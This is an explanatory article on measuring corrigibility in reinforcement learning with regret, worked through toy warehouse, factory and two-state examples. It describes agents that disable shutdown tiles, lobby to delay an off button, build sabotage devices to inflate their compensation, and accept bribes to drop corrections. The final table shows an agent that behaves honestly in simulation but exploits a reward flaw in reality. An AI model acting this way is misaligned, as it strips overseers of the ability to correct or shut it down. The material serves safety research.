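# Regret-based measures of corrigibility in reinforcement learning

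## What are corrigibility, interruption and regret?

Corrigibility is the disposition of an artificial agent to accept correction. A corrigible agent does not resist or manipulate its principal, the person or body entitled to interrupt it, shut it down or change what it pursues. Regret, a quantity from decision theory and machine learning, is the difference between the value an agent could have obtained by acting as well as possible and the value it obtains by acting as it does. Regret-based measures of corrigibility quantify, in units of reward, how much an agent loses by being corrected, how much it would gain by resisting, or how much the principal gains or loses by stepping in. These measures are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards how to act.

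### The 2015 desiderata

Corrigibility concerns whether an agent will cooperate when its designers try to fix their mistakes. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) describe it in roughly these terms in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the word to the technical literature in *Corrigibility*, with a broad informal definition. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it or at least report the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself.

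They then simplified the problem to a single shutdown button. Their agent maximises expected utility, which means that a utility function assigns a number to each course of events and the agent picks the action with the highest average number. They proposed that this function must meet at least five conditions.

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
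3. It gives no incentive to press the button or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It gives an incentive to build subordinate and successor agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the ordinary task utility that the programmers wrote down.

Conditions 2 and 3 are in tension. Suppose the agent earns a fixed payoff for shutting down after a button press. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will sacrifice some task performance to make a press less likely if the payoff is too low, or to cause one if it is too high. In the second case, it might even do harm on purpose so that somebody presses the button.

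Conditions 4 and 5 are also in tension. Making every new piece of software obey shutdown commands takes time and effort that an agent focused only on its task would use for the task instead. The 2015 paper leaves open how much time and effort the agent should devote to this, since its list of conditions does not set an amount.

None of the utility functions that Soares and colleagues examined met all five conditions. Nayebi (2025) claims in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward function can meet them across a certain class of environments. Each environment in the class contains a shutdown action that yields zero reward from then on, a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum, and catastrophic states that the reward function wrongly scores as positive. The result depends heavily on the tampering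 action, because a reward maximiser has an obvious reason to take it instead of shutting down. It is therefore less informative about environments without one.

### Interruption, shutdown and goal update

Shutdown is, in the 2015 paper's words, "a brute form of correction", and principals have gentler ones. An interruption overrides the agent's actions, for a while or for good, and shutdown is the permanent case. Someone who takes the controls of a warehouse robot for ten seconds while a colleague walks past has interrupted it. The robot's job is the same afterwards. (If this happens during training it also changes the experience from which the robot learns, which is a problem in its own right.)

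A goal update changes what the agent is rewarded for. For example, the robot earns reward for bringing parcels to dock A until noon, and for bringing them to dock B after that. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives three main reasons to want such a change: the developer specified the wrong goal, the agent learned the right goal badly, or the developer's wishes have changed.

Hudson also observes that the categories overlap. One can describe a shutdown as a goal update, and a goal update as shutting down one agent and replacing it with another. Both stop deliveries, so they have the same effect on the number of parcels at dock A. They differ afterwards because an update leaves a working robot on the floor, and that robot might use up resources needed for the old goal.

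### A robot, a goal and a button

Researchers usually describe an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of test environments built at DeepMind, includes a small example. A robot has to cross a warehouse, drawn as a grid, to reach a goal cell. Its route passes through a narrow corridor that contains an interruption cell. Half the time, entering that cell freezes the robot there until the episode ends. The robot can disable the interruption by stepping on a button elsewhere on the grid, but this makes the walk longer.

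An MDP has a handful of ingredients:

- The **state** records whatever bears on what happens next. Here that means the robot's cell, whether the button is down, whether an interruption is under way and how many steps remain.
- The **actions** are left, right, up and down.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. The 50% chance of freezing sits here. "Markov" means that the earlier history makes no further difference.
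- The **reward function** R assigns a number to each step. The robot gets −1 per step and +50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.
- The **discount factor** γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 50 on the seventh step counts for only about 27 at the start.

A policy is a rule that selects an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a policy π under R is the total discounted reward that it brings on average:

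V(π, R) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ is the reward on the second, and so on, and E is the average over chance events. An optimal policy has the highest possible value. An action value, usually written Q, is the same sum when the agent takes a particular first action and then follows a given policy.

Leike and colleagues applied no discounting within the environment, so the return is simply the sum of the rewards. In an example with made-up distances, the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour over the button takes 13. On the direct route, the robot gets 50 − 7 = 43 if nothing stops it and −100 if it freezes, an average of −28.5. The detour always gives 50 − 13 = 37, so the optimal policy is to press the button.

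Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Off-Switch Game* that a rational agent has reason to stay switched on, even without a built-in wish to survive, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. The incentive can also favour shutdown. If shutdown means a return of zero from then on, an agent gains by avoiding it when it expects positive reward and by seeking it when it expects negative reward.

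The same calculation applies when programmers try to change the agent's goal. The agent scores the future with its current reward function, and the dock A function gives an afternoon of deliveries to dock B a score of zero. Learning that its programmers meant dock B all along does not change that score. Soares and colleagues stress that when an agent maximising one utility function learns that its makers intended another, it has by default an incentive to stop them from making the switch, because the switch rates poorly by its current function.

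### Regret

Regret compares a policy with the best policy in some stated set. Write Π for the comparison set:

Regret(π; Π, R) = max V(π′, R) − V(π, R), where π′ ranges over Π

If Π has no best member, the least upper bound of the values replaces the maximum. The formula yields a number only once Π and the reward function are specified, and changing either can change the result substantially.

A policy's regret depends on the set of policies it is compared with. The direct walk has regret 37 − (−28.5) = 65.5 when compared with every policy the robot could follow, but zero regret when compared only with policies that leave the button alone, because none of them does better. Regret can even be negative if the policy being judged is outside the set. For example, the detour has regret −65.5 when compared with the policies that never touch the button. Readers can therefore learn very little from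 a report that a robot "has regret 65.5" or "has no regret" unless they know which set was used.

Much of machine learning uses cumulative regret to judge a learner while it is still finding out what works. For example, if two levers pay one coin with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the better lever yields 60 coins on average over 100 pulls. A learner that spends 30 of its pulls on the worse lever expects 57, so its regret is 3. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This is desirable with the levers, but in the warehouse, a learner whose average regret against the set of all policies shrinks to zero has found the button.

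### What the agent optimises and what the principal wants

Regret also depends on the choice of reward function. Leike and colleagues gave each of their environments a reward function R, which the agent optimises, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and scores how well it does what the designers want. R* therefore represents what the principal wants. Soares and colleagues similarly distinguish the utility function an agent has from the one its programmers intended.

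In the warehouse, R* equals the ordinary reward on episodes without an interruption. If we read this as an average over those episodes alone, the direct walk scores 43 and the detour 37. Pressing the button therefore gains the robot 65.5 under R but loses it 6 under R*, so a policy with zero regret under one function has positive regret under the other.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this R* is a rough stand-in. It can break down if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming, and it could introduce a bias if someone used it as a training objective. A larger limitation is that nobody has R* written down outside a purpose-built test world. Elsewhere, it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer would like to see. Regret under R* is therefore easy to compute on a ten-by-ten grid, but in other settings it mostly has to be estimated or assumed.

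Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the suite. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly by the hidden function in the environments where the two functions differ. The experimenters expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for optimizing a function it never observes.

### Why measure a degree?

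Definitions of corrigibility tend to be binary. Hudson, who applies the term to goals rather than agents, calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive updates sent through the proper channels never changes which actions are optimal.

A verdict of this kind treats very different cases alike. If the chance of interruption in the warehouse falls from 50% to 5%, the direct walk is worth 35.85 and the detour remains worth 37, so the optimal policy still presses the button. But the advantage of pressing it has fallen from 65.5 to 1.15. Making the detour two steps longer would now remove the incentive, whereas at 50% the incentive would remain even if the detour were 65 steps longer. An engineer deciding how well to guard an off switch would want to know which of these situations applies. The size of the advantage also matters for learned agents, because training seldom produces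 a perfectly optimal policy and an agent may never discover an advantage of 1.15. The number needs careful interpretation, though, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the regret by ten without changing the robot's best course.

No measure of this kind has become standard, and the existing ones measure different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute an incentive to defer, which is the expected value of letting a human decide minus that of the best alternative. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis, has a section on "corrigible regret minimization". The regret there is the principal's, meaning how badly an agent can do by the true reward function if a supervisor can correct it after a certain number of steps. The thesis defines perfect corrigibility as the supervisor's ability to change the agent's policy to any other policy. This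 definition describes the supervisor's power but doesn't directly cover whether the agent would try to take that power away.

"Does not resist shutdown" can be defined in more than one way. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a deliberately weak definition and contrasts it with a stricter one from earlier work, shutdown instructability. Under the weak definition, an agent may resist for a time, for example by blocking its off switch for an hour, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it later shuts down.

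## Which loss of value is measured, and whose?

No paper appears to define "corrigibility regret". The closest term is "proportional regret" in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which measures the principal's loss. The thesis bounds this loss for agents that a supervisor can correct. Other papers compute other losses, often without naming them. Four losses are easy to confuse: interruption loss, compliance regret, the learning gap and the principal's regret. These are descriptive labels, not established terms.

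### A tile and a detour

A simplified version of the warehouse robot is enough to compute all four. The robot starts five steps from a goal worth 1. On the second step of the direct route it enters a tile that shuts it down permanently with probability 1/2. The alternative is a detour of eight steps, which disables the tile and reaches the goal for certain. Moving costs nothing, but a reward on step n counts for only 0.9ⁿ of its full amount. (Discounting here starts one step earlier than in the formula for V above, which shrinks every value by the same factor.)

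- The direct route is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590 if nothing interrupts the robot.
- With the tile active, the direct route is worth half of that, 0.295.
- The detour is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.430.

A robot that maximises R therefore takes the detour.

### Interruption loss

Let F be an environment free of interruptions and I the same environment with them. The interruption loss of a policy π is how much less it earns in the second:

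Interruption loss(π) = V(π, R; F) − V(π, R; I)

For the direct route this is 0.590 − 0.295 = 0.295. For the detour it is zero, because the tile never fires.

Interruption loss compares the same policy in two environments, so it isn't strictly a regret, which compares two policies in one environment. It measures how much value an agent loses to interruptions if it doesn't change its policy, but not whether the agent could do anything about them. The robot's interruption loss would still be 0.295 if we bolted it to a rail so that it could never reach the button. The loss can also be negative, since a robot that someone stops at the top of a staircase may well collect more reward than one that keeps going.

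The period over which we count the reward also matters. Hudson proves that, under a stated condition, a suitable transformation makes a goal corrigible without reducing performance. But the theorem compares values only up to the first update, so it leaves out any later loss of value under the original goal.

### The veto discount

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes much the same quantity in general terms. An agent pursues a goal while some people hold a standing power to revoke the goal or switch the agent off. Let X* be the expected attainment of the goal if nobody ever used that power, v the probability that somebody uses it, and L the average loss when they do. The possible override then puts a discount on the goal:

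d = vL, so expected attainment = X* − vL

In the tile example, X* is 0.590 and v is 1/2. L is also 0.590, since the robot loses everything it would have earned if it is shut down. The discount is 0.295, which equals the interruption loss of the direct route.

Clark's main claim about this discount is that attainment falls as v rises, whatever the goal. This requires that the goal takes time to achieve, that it stays unchanged until the agent achieves it, and that its satisfaction does not itself consist in human welfare. The agent's preferences must also be complete and consistent enough for a single number to represent them, so the argument does not apply to an agent with deliberately incomplete preferences.

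The most demanding assumption is that the agent holds its goal as "settled". Clark uses this to mean that the agent expects no benefit from being overridden, either from learning something useful about its goal or from having its mistakes caught. Certainty about the goal isn't enough, because an agent that knows exactly what it wants may still expect its overseers to stop it from making mistakes, in which case d can be negative.

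Clark also holds fixed the people's capacity to intervene, the resources they supply to the agent, and the value lost when they intervene. If the value lost varies, the claim can fail. Suppose v rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because more cautious supervisors join the team, and they mostly pause the robot instead of shutting it down. If L drops from 0.590 to 0.3, the discount falls from 0.295 to 0.24 even though interventions have become more common.

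Clark concedes that, with all these conditions attached, the claim is "nearly analytic". It nearly restates what it means for interventions to cause a loss of value. How much the claim matters for real systems depends on whether they hold their goals as settled. Clark describes that question as contested, and as untested where it concerns the systems' confidence in their own competence.

Clark adds that a lower v is an incentive for the agent when it has a worthwhile way to lower v, and "a regret where none is available". This use of "regret" is almost the reverse of compliance regret, which is positive only when the agent would gain by resisting.

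### Compliance regret

Let Π be the set of all policies and C the subset of policies that do not block correction. Then

Compliance regret = max V(π, R; I) over Π − max V(π, R; I) over C

In the example this is 0.430 − 0.295 = 0.135. The number can't be negative, because every policy in C is also in Π. It measures how much more value is available under a given reward function and environment when policies outside C are allowed, so it is the same whether or not a particular robot has found the button.

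With a shutdown probability of p, the direct route is worth (1 − p) × 0.590, so the detour, worth 0.430, is better only if p exceeds about 27%.

| Chance of shutdown | Value of direct route | Interruption loss of direct route | Compliance regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.561 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.472 | 0.118 | 0 |
| 27.1% | 0.430 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.135 |
| 90% | 0.059 | 0.531 | 0.371 |

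At 20%, the robot loses 0.118 on average to the tile, but it has no reason to disable it. The delay from the detour would lose it 0.590 − 0.430 = 0.160, which is more than it would save. In this example, compliance regret is the interruption loss minus the loss from evasion, or zero if the loss from evasion is larger. The same arithmetic works for the made-up distances in Leike and colleagues' warehouse. There the interruption loss of the direct walk is 43 − (−28.5) = 71.5, the loss from the detour is 6, and the difference is the 65.5 found earlier.

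An engineer can therefore remove the incentive in two ways. Interrupting less often, or so that each interruption loses less value, lowers the interruption loss. Making the off switch harder to reach raises the loss from evasion but leaves the interruption loss unchanged. Compliance regret can be zero in either case, but the difference matters if the robot later finds a shortcut to the switch.

Someone also has to decide which policies belong in C. *Human Control* (2023), which uses shutdown instructability, provides a precedent with a constrained optimisation that picks the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet three constraints. The agent must shut down whenever the human tells it to (obedience), the human must still ask for a shutdown when one is needed (vigilance), and the expected utility under shutdown must not be negative. Subtracting the value of this policy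 from the unconstrained maximum would give a compliance regret. But the method requires an agent that understands obedience and vigilance, and a variant with different constraints guarantees only a weaker property.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on agents that learn a human's reward function, describes a stricter requirement. The agent defers to the human wherever there is a button, "and indeed whenever its actions can change the probability of shutdown".

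The choice of C can determine whether compliance regret is zero. Suppose the example also has a seven-step route that goes around the tile without touching the button. This route is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478, more than either of the others. If C includes every policy that leaves the button alone, the new route is compliant and compliance regret is zero. If C excludes policies that lower the chance of shutdown, only the direct route remains and compliance regret is 0.478 − 0.295 = 0.183. R gives the new route the same score whether the robot is avoiding a hazard, which is sensible, or avoiding a supervisor, which is not.

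*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests treating corrigibility as a continuum and calls for a definition of "approximate" corrigibility. An upper limit on compliance regret would be one candidate, provided the regret is first put on a common scale.

### The learning gap

The losses so far assume that the agent already knows its environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which the agent is still learning. They study when the best policy lets a human switch the agent off, and contrast this with Orseau and Armstrong's work on when an agent can still learn the best policy despite being switched off.

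The learning gap belongs to the second problem. Let π_F be the policy that an agent learns without interruptions and π_I the one that it learns with them:

Learning gap = V(π_F, R; F) − V(π_I, R; F)

Both values are for the environment without interruptions, so the gap measures what the agent learned separately from what later happens to it. Suppose a robot trains with the tile active and learns to take the eight-step detour, then keeps taking it after we remove the tile. Its learning gap is 0.590 − 0.430 = 0.160. If the tile had fired only 20% of the time during training, a perfect learner would have learned the direct route and the gap would be zero.

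Leike and colleagues trace the difficulty to a mismatch in the data. An interrupted agent sees what happened after someone overrode it, but not what would have happened otherwise. The robot in the example correctly learned the best policy for the warehouse it trained in, but that wasn't the warehouse its designers had in mind.

The sign of the gap here depends on the test environment. If we leave the tile in place and test both policies there, the robot trained without interruptions gets 0.295 and the one trained with them gets 0.430, a gap of −0.135. A designer who looked only at that number would conclude that interruptions had improved the training. They did improve it as measured by R, because the robot learned from them to disable its off switch.

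### The principal's regret

All three losses so far use the agent's reward R. The principal's regret uses the principal's R* instead:

Principal's regret(π) = max V(π′, R*) over Π − V(π, R*)

This number depends on why the tile fires. Suppose it fires when a colleague is in the corridor, and a collision would lower the principal's return by 1, discounted to the start. The detour disables the tile, so the robot delivers its parcel but hits somebody half the time. The detour's value under R* is 0.430 − 0.5 = −0.070. The direct route is worth 0.295 under both R and R*, because the tile prevents every collision. The principal's regret is therefore 0.295 − (−0.070) = 0.365 for the detour and zero for the direct route.

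If the tile is instead faulty and fires at random, and the corridor is always empty, R* is the same as R. The principal's regret is then zero for the detour and 0.135 for the direct route, which equals the compliance regret. The principal would be better off if the robot disabled the tile. Compliance regret is 0.135 whether there is a colleague in the corridor or the tile is faulty, because R is the same in both cases.

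*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* computes a version of the principal's regret for goal updates. An agent follows some policy π for t steps, after which a supervisor switches it to the best policy for the true reward function. The thesis divides the resulting loss by the gap between the best and worst possible values:

Proportional regret = [V(best, R*) − V(π for t steps, then best, R*)] / [V(best, R*) − V(worst, R*)]

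If the agent can always get back to its starting state within k more steps, this ratio is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever the true reward function is. An agent that returns to the start after its correction and then behaves optimally has spent t + k steps before it begins to earn the full optimal value, which is therefore discounted by γ^(t+k). An agent that follows the best policy from the moment of correction does at least as well. A small example in the thesis, with one mistaken step and one step back, reaches the limit exactly.

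With γ = 0.9, that limit is 19%. With ten mistaken steps and five to undo them, it rises to 79%, which is a weak guarantee. The result also assumes that the supervisor's switch works, and it doesn't cover the tile, because a robot that has shut down for good can't return to its starting point.

### Paying the agent for the interruption

Designers can also use the interruption loss to correct the robot's incentives. If a shutdown reduces the robot's reward, they can add the same amount back into its reward function, so that it has no incentive to cause or prevent the shutdown.

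Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, set out the general rule. An agent has reward function R₀ and policy π₀, and somebody wants to change these to R₁ and π₁. At the moment of the change, the agent receives

Compensation = V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

where each V is the future reward that the agent expects from that moment on. The payment replaces what the agent would have earned under the old arrangement and takes away whatever it stands to gain from the new one. For an agent that maximises reward, Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this produces a clean handover. Until the change, the agent acts optimally for the old reward function, including its long-term plans. After the change, it acts optimally for the new one.

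In the tile example, the robot is three steps from the goal when it reaches the tile, so it expects a discounted return of 0.9³ = 0.729. After a shutdown it expects 0. The compensation is therefore 0.729, which the robot receives on the second step if the tile shuts it down. At the start, this compensation is worth ½ × 0.9² × 0.729 = 0.295, which equals the interruption loss and restores the value of the direct route to 0.590. That value is the same for any probability of shutdown, because the robot receives either the goal reward or compensation of equal value.

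A smaller shutdown reward of about 0.334 would be enough to keep the robot off the detour, since it makes up for the compliance regret of 0.135. But the robot would still prefer a lower chance of shutdown, and it would take a shorter detour if it found one, such as a six-step route worth 0.531. The full shutdown reward removes the incentive to take any detour that is no shorter than the direct route, so the designers don't need to know which ways around the tile exist. If the shutdown reward is too large, the robot would prefer a higher chance of shutdown, as it would with a reward of 1, which makes the direct route worth 0.700.

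The second half of the formula matters when the agent expects to gain from the change. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot at a concert venue first hands out wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone with a wristband. Random checks by a human catch only 1% of its mistakes. If the robot maximises the sum of its rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns 0.99 per visitor on average, against about 0.50 for judging honestly. Compensation at the switch between jobs cancels the reward it expects from selling drinks. The robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still sells drinks to anyone wearing one.

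Honest judgement is only slightly better for the robot, though. On the paper's own probabilities, it loses 1/300 per visitor in penalties, compared with 1/200 for giving everyone a wristband. Compensation removed the reason to cheat and left the robot with only the weak incentive to judge honestly that the first reward function had provided.

The calculation must also use the agent's own beliefs. If the robot in the corridor wrongly expects a value of 0.8 after the tile, a compensating reward of 0.729 is 0.071 less than what it expects to lose, so it will give up a little reward to avoid a shutdown.

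### Holtman's correction function

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, built the same subtraction into a simulated agent that runs a car factory. At each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby the public. People will eventually press a button to end petrol production, and lobbying changes when they press it. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car built before the press, −2 for each one built after it, and 1 for each electric car at any time. It therefore gains 10, before discounting, for each step the press is delayed, and loses 2 each time it lobbies.

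Without any correction, the agent lobbies heavily. When each act of lobbying delays the button press by two steps, the button is never pressed. Holtman found that raising the reward for electric cars after the press to 2 removes the incentive to lobby. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. But someone would have to set this reward correctly before starting the agent. If people chose it at the time of the press, the agent could lobby them about that too.

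Holtman's agent instead computes the balance itself when somebody presses the button. With R_N as the reward function before the press and R_S as the one after it, the correction function is

f = V(R_N) − V(R_S)

The agent receives the payment f once, at the press. With this payment, the simulated agent built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and switched to electric cars at every level of lobbying power from 0.2 to 5. The agent knows its world perfectly and never has to learn, so the simulations test the logic of the payment but not how a trained system would respond to it.

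Indifference leaves no margin for error, because the correction cancels only the value of the change of goal. Any small side benefit can therefore lead the agent to press or disable the button itself. Holtman let an agent do either, and varied how many cars it built while doing so. The agent left the button alone when interfering lowered output by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when interfering raised output by 1%. Holtman's remedy is to make sure that interfering with the button always uses up resources.

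The agent may also have little reason to keep the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent that deleted its compensation would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new arrangement, so that the agent benefits from keeping the compensation. Holtman tested a related case by offering the agent extra petrol cars as a bribe to remove its correction function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then went back to lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function raised the accepted bribe to 5,006 cars. With a penalty this large, however, the agent may devote a lot of resources to guarding its reward function against unlikely hazards, and anyone who threatens to alter the function can extort cars from the agent.

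The agent can also inflate the correction term f. Since f subtracts the value of the future under R_S, the agent gains if that value looks worse. Holtman found that the agent would build a device that sabotages electric car production if it detects an agent running on R_S. The device would never go off, because the real agent runs on a combined reward function even after the press. But the agent's calculation of V(R_S) would include the sabotage, which would lower V(R_S) and raise f. The agent would then lobby for an earlier press. Holtman removes this incentive with a revised correction that keeps R_S outside the modelled world, where no device can detect it.

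Even a correction that works as intended can leave the principal worse off. Holtman's agent broadly plans as though the button will never be pressed, so it has no reason to make investments that prepare for what follows a press. A factory manager who expected a ban on petrol cars, by contrast, would start getting ready to make electric ones.

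## Does interruption stop an agent from learning the best policy?

The compensation schemes of Holtman and of Armstrong and O'Rourke need a reliable estimate of future reward, which an agent that is still learning doesn't have. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for a way to interrupt such an agent repeatedly without changing what it eventually learns.

Their motivating example is a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it in. Trips outside then earn only 0.5 on average, so the robot has more reason to stay in and sort, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important. Discarding the data from interrupted trips doesn't solve the problem in general, because deleting data selectively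 can also bias a learner. For example, a robot trained only on the dry trips would conclude that it never rains.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers got the reward function right, so R equals R*. They ask only whether interruptions distort learning.

### Interruption as a change of policy

Their first step is to treat an interruption as something the agent does, not something the world does to it. The environment responds to actions exactly as before, but for a while the agent follows a policy that someone has imposed on it. An interruption scheme has three parts:

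- The **trigger** I gives a number between 0 and 1 for each possible history. It might be 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator has sent a stop signal.
- The **sequence** θ₁, θ₂, … limits how often the trigger takes effect. The chance of an interruption at step t is θₜ times I.
- The **interruption policy** π_INT determines what the agent does meanwhile, such as standing still or backing away.

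If the agent's own policy is π and the history so far is h, it takes action a with probability

θₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

Orseau and Armstrong define θ as the chance that the agent complies once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that a human presses it. At θ = 0.9, one press in ten has no effect.

### Why some presses have to fail

The off switch sometimes does nothing so that the agent can keep exploring. The convergence proofs for these learners require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If an interruption overrides the robot every time it reaches a certain cell, the robot never finds out what its other actions there would have led to. So θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, has to stay below 1 during learning, although a useful off switch needs it to approach 1.

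The probability θ that an interruption takes effect when the trigger fires can't approach 1 too quickly. Suppose the agent has m actions, picks one at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. In a state where the trigger always fires, an action that the agent doesn't rate highest and the interruption policy doesn't use has probability (1 − θ)ε/m on each visit. The agent will try that action infinitely often only if these probabilities add up to infinity over all visits.

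Orseau and Armstrong let both ε and 1 − θ shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state. Their product then shrinks as 1/n, and its sum over all visits, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. If 1 − θ shrank as 1/n instead, the product would shrink as 1/n^1.5, and the sum would be only about 2.6. With four actions, the agent would then try the neglected action an average of 0.65 times over infinitely many visits.

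With the 1/√n schedule, the agent still ignores about one press in 100 on its 10,000th visit to a state. Another permitted schedule, θₜ = 1 − c/log t with c between 0 and 1, depends on the total number of steps t. At c = 1, the agent ignores about 14% of presses after 1,000 steps, 7% after a million and 5% after a billion. A smaller c lowers these figures immediately but slows exploration in the states where people most often step in.

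The limit on θ matters only where the trigger is certain or almost certain to fire. On the warehouse tile, half of all entries go uninterrupted even at θ = 1, so the robot can still explore there.

### A gap that vanishes

The definition of safe interruptibility compares the learner with π*, the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted. Let hₜ be the history that the interrupted learner has produced by step t, and let V(π | hₜ) be the value of following π from that point on with no further interruptions. Then

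gapₜ = V(π* | hₜ) − V(π | hₜ)

The strong condition, called strong asymptotic optimality, is that gapₜ → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1. The weak condition is that the average gap tends to zero:

(gap₁ + gap₂ + … + gapₜ)/t → 0

An agent is safely interruptible, in the strong or the weak sense, if for every trigger and every interruption policy there is some sequence θₜ rising to 1 under which the corresponding condition holds. Both conditions concern the learning gap over time, measured relative to the best uninterrupted policy.

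A limit does not restrict what happens in any finite period. A robot that delivers nothing for its first million steps and delivers perfectly afterwards meets the strong condition. So does a robot whose gap is 1/√t, although its gaps add up to about 2,000 after a million steps and their sum grows without bound. The weak condition is looser and allows the gap to jump back to 1 whenever the step number is a perfect square, because these jumps become rare enough for the average gap to approach zero. The definition sets no rate of convergence, so two agents that both satisfy it can lose very different amounts.

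The gap leaves out two other kinds of loss. It omits the reward that the agent misses while someone is overriding it, because both values assume no further interruptions. It also omits the loss from mistakes that have already left the agent in a worse state, because both values start from that state. If the robot has driven down a stairwell and broken, even the best policy earns nothing from the bottom of the stairs, so the gap is zero. Both values start from the learner's current state because, where some mistakes are irreversible, no learner can be sure of matching an agent that knew the world from the start.

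The condition rules out a policy that adapts to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show this with an environment of two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay put and earn 0.9, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, always earning 1 is worth 2. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, that policy is worth less than 1.75, while staying put is worth 1.8. An agent that maximises reward given the interruptions therefore stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. The gap between its value and that of the best policy without interruptions stays at 0.2.

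### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that store an estimated action value Q(s, a) for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, each moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target

- Q-learning: target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′ available in s′
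- Sarsa: target = r + γ Q(s′, a_next), where a_next is the action that the agent actually takes next

In the two-state example, suppose the table already holds the correct values for a world without interruptions. In the second state, the productive action is worth 2 and the forced action is worth 1. In the first state, moving on is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.9.

The agent now moves to the second state and an interruption forces it to take the bad action. The Q-learning target for the move is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the maximum is the value of the productive action, whether or not the agent took it. The Sarsa target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If half of the visits end in an interruption, the Sarsa targets average 1.75, which is below the 1.9 for staying, so the Sarsa agent learns to stay in the first state.

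When Q-learning is interrupted, it updates only the value of the forced action, which is in fact low, and leaves the value of the productive action unchanged. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

The proposed fix for Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, changes one term. It uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy in s′, rather than the value of the action the agent was forced to take. In the example, the drawn action is nearly always the productive one, so the target returns to 2, apart from some exploration.

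The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A permanent shutdown built into the environment breaks this condition because the agent cannot leave the shutdown state. The results therefore apply to temporary interruptions, or to training in episodes that start afresh.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that the difference between the two algorithms depends on the equation each satisfies in the limit. Researchers often attribute it to whether an algorithm learns off-policy, and so can evaluate one policy while following another, or on-policy, evaluating the policy it follows. But Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt generalise as "virtual Sarsa", learns on-policy and still ignores interruptions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa both converge to the best policy for a world in which nobody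 modifies the agent's actions. This holds for any kind of modification, including one that depends on the agent's whole policy.

Ignoring a supervisor can lose an agent much of its reward. Langlois and Everitt built a task in which the agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it for real, and can either complete the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Exploiting the flaw gives a reward of 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, while honest work gives 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the job and the agent receives −3. The agent's choice between simulation and reality is randomly reversed 10% of the time.

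| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

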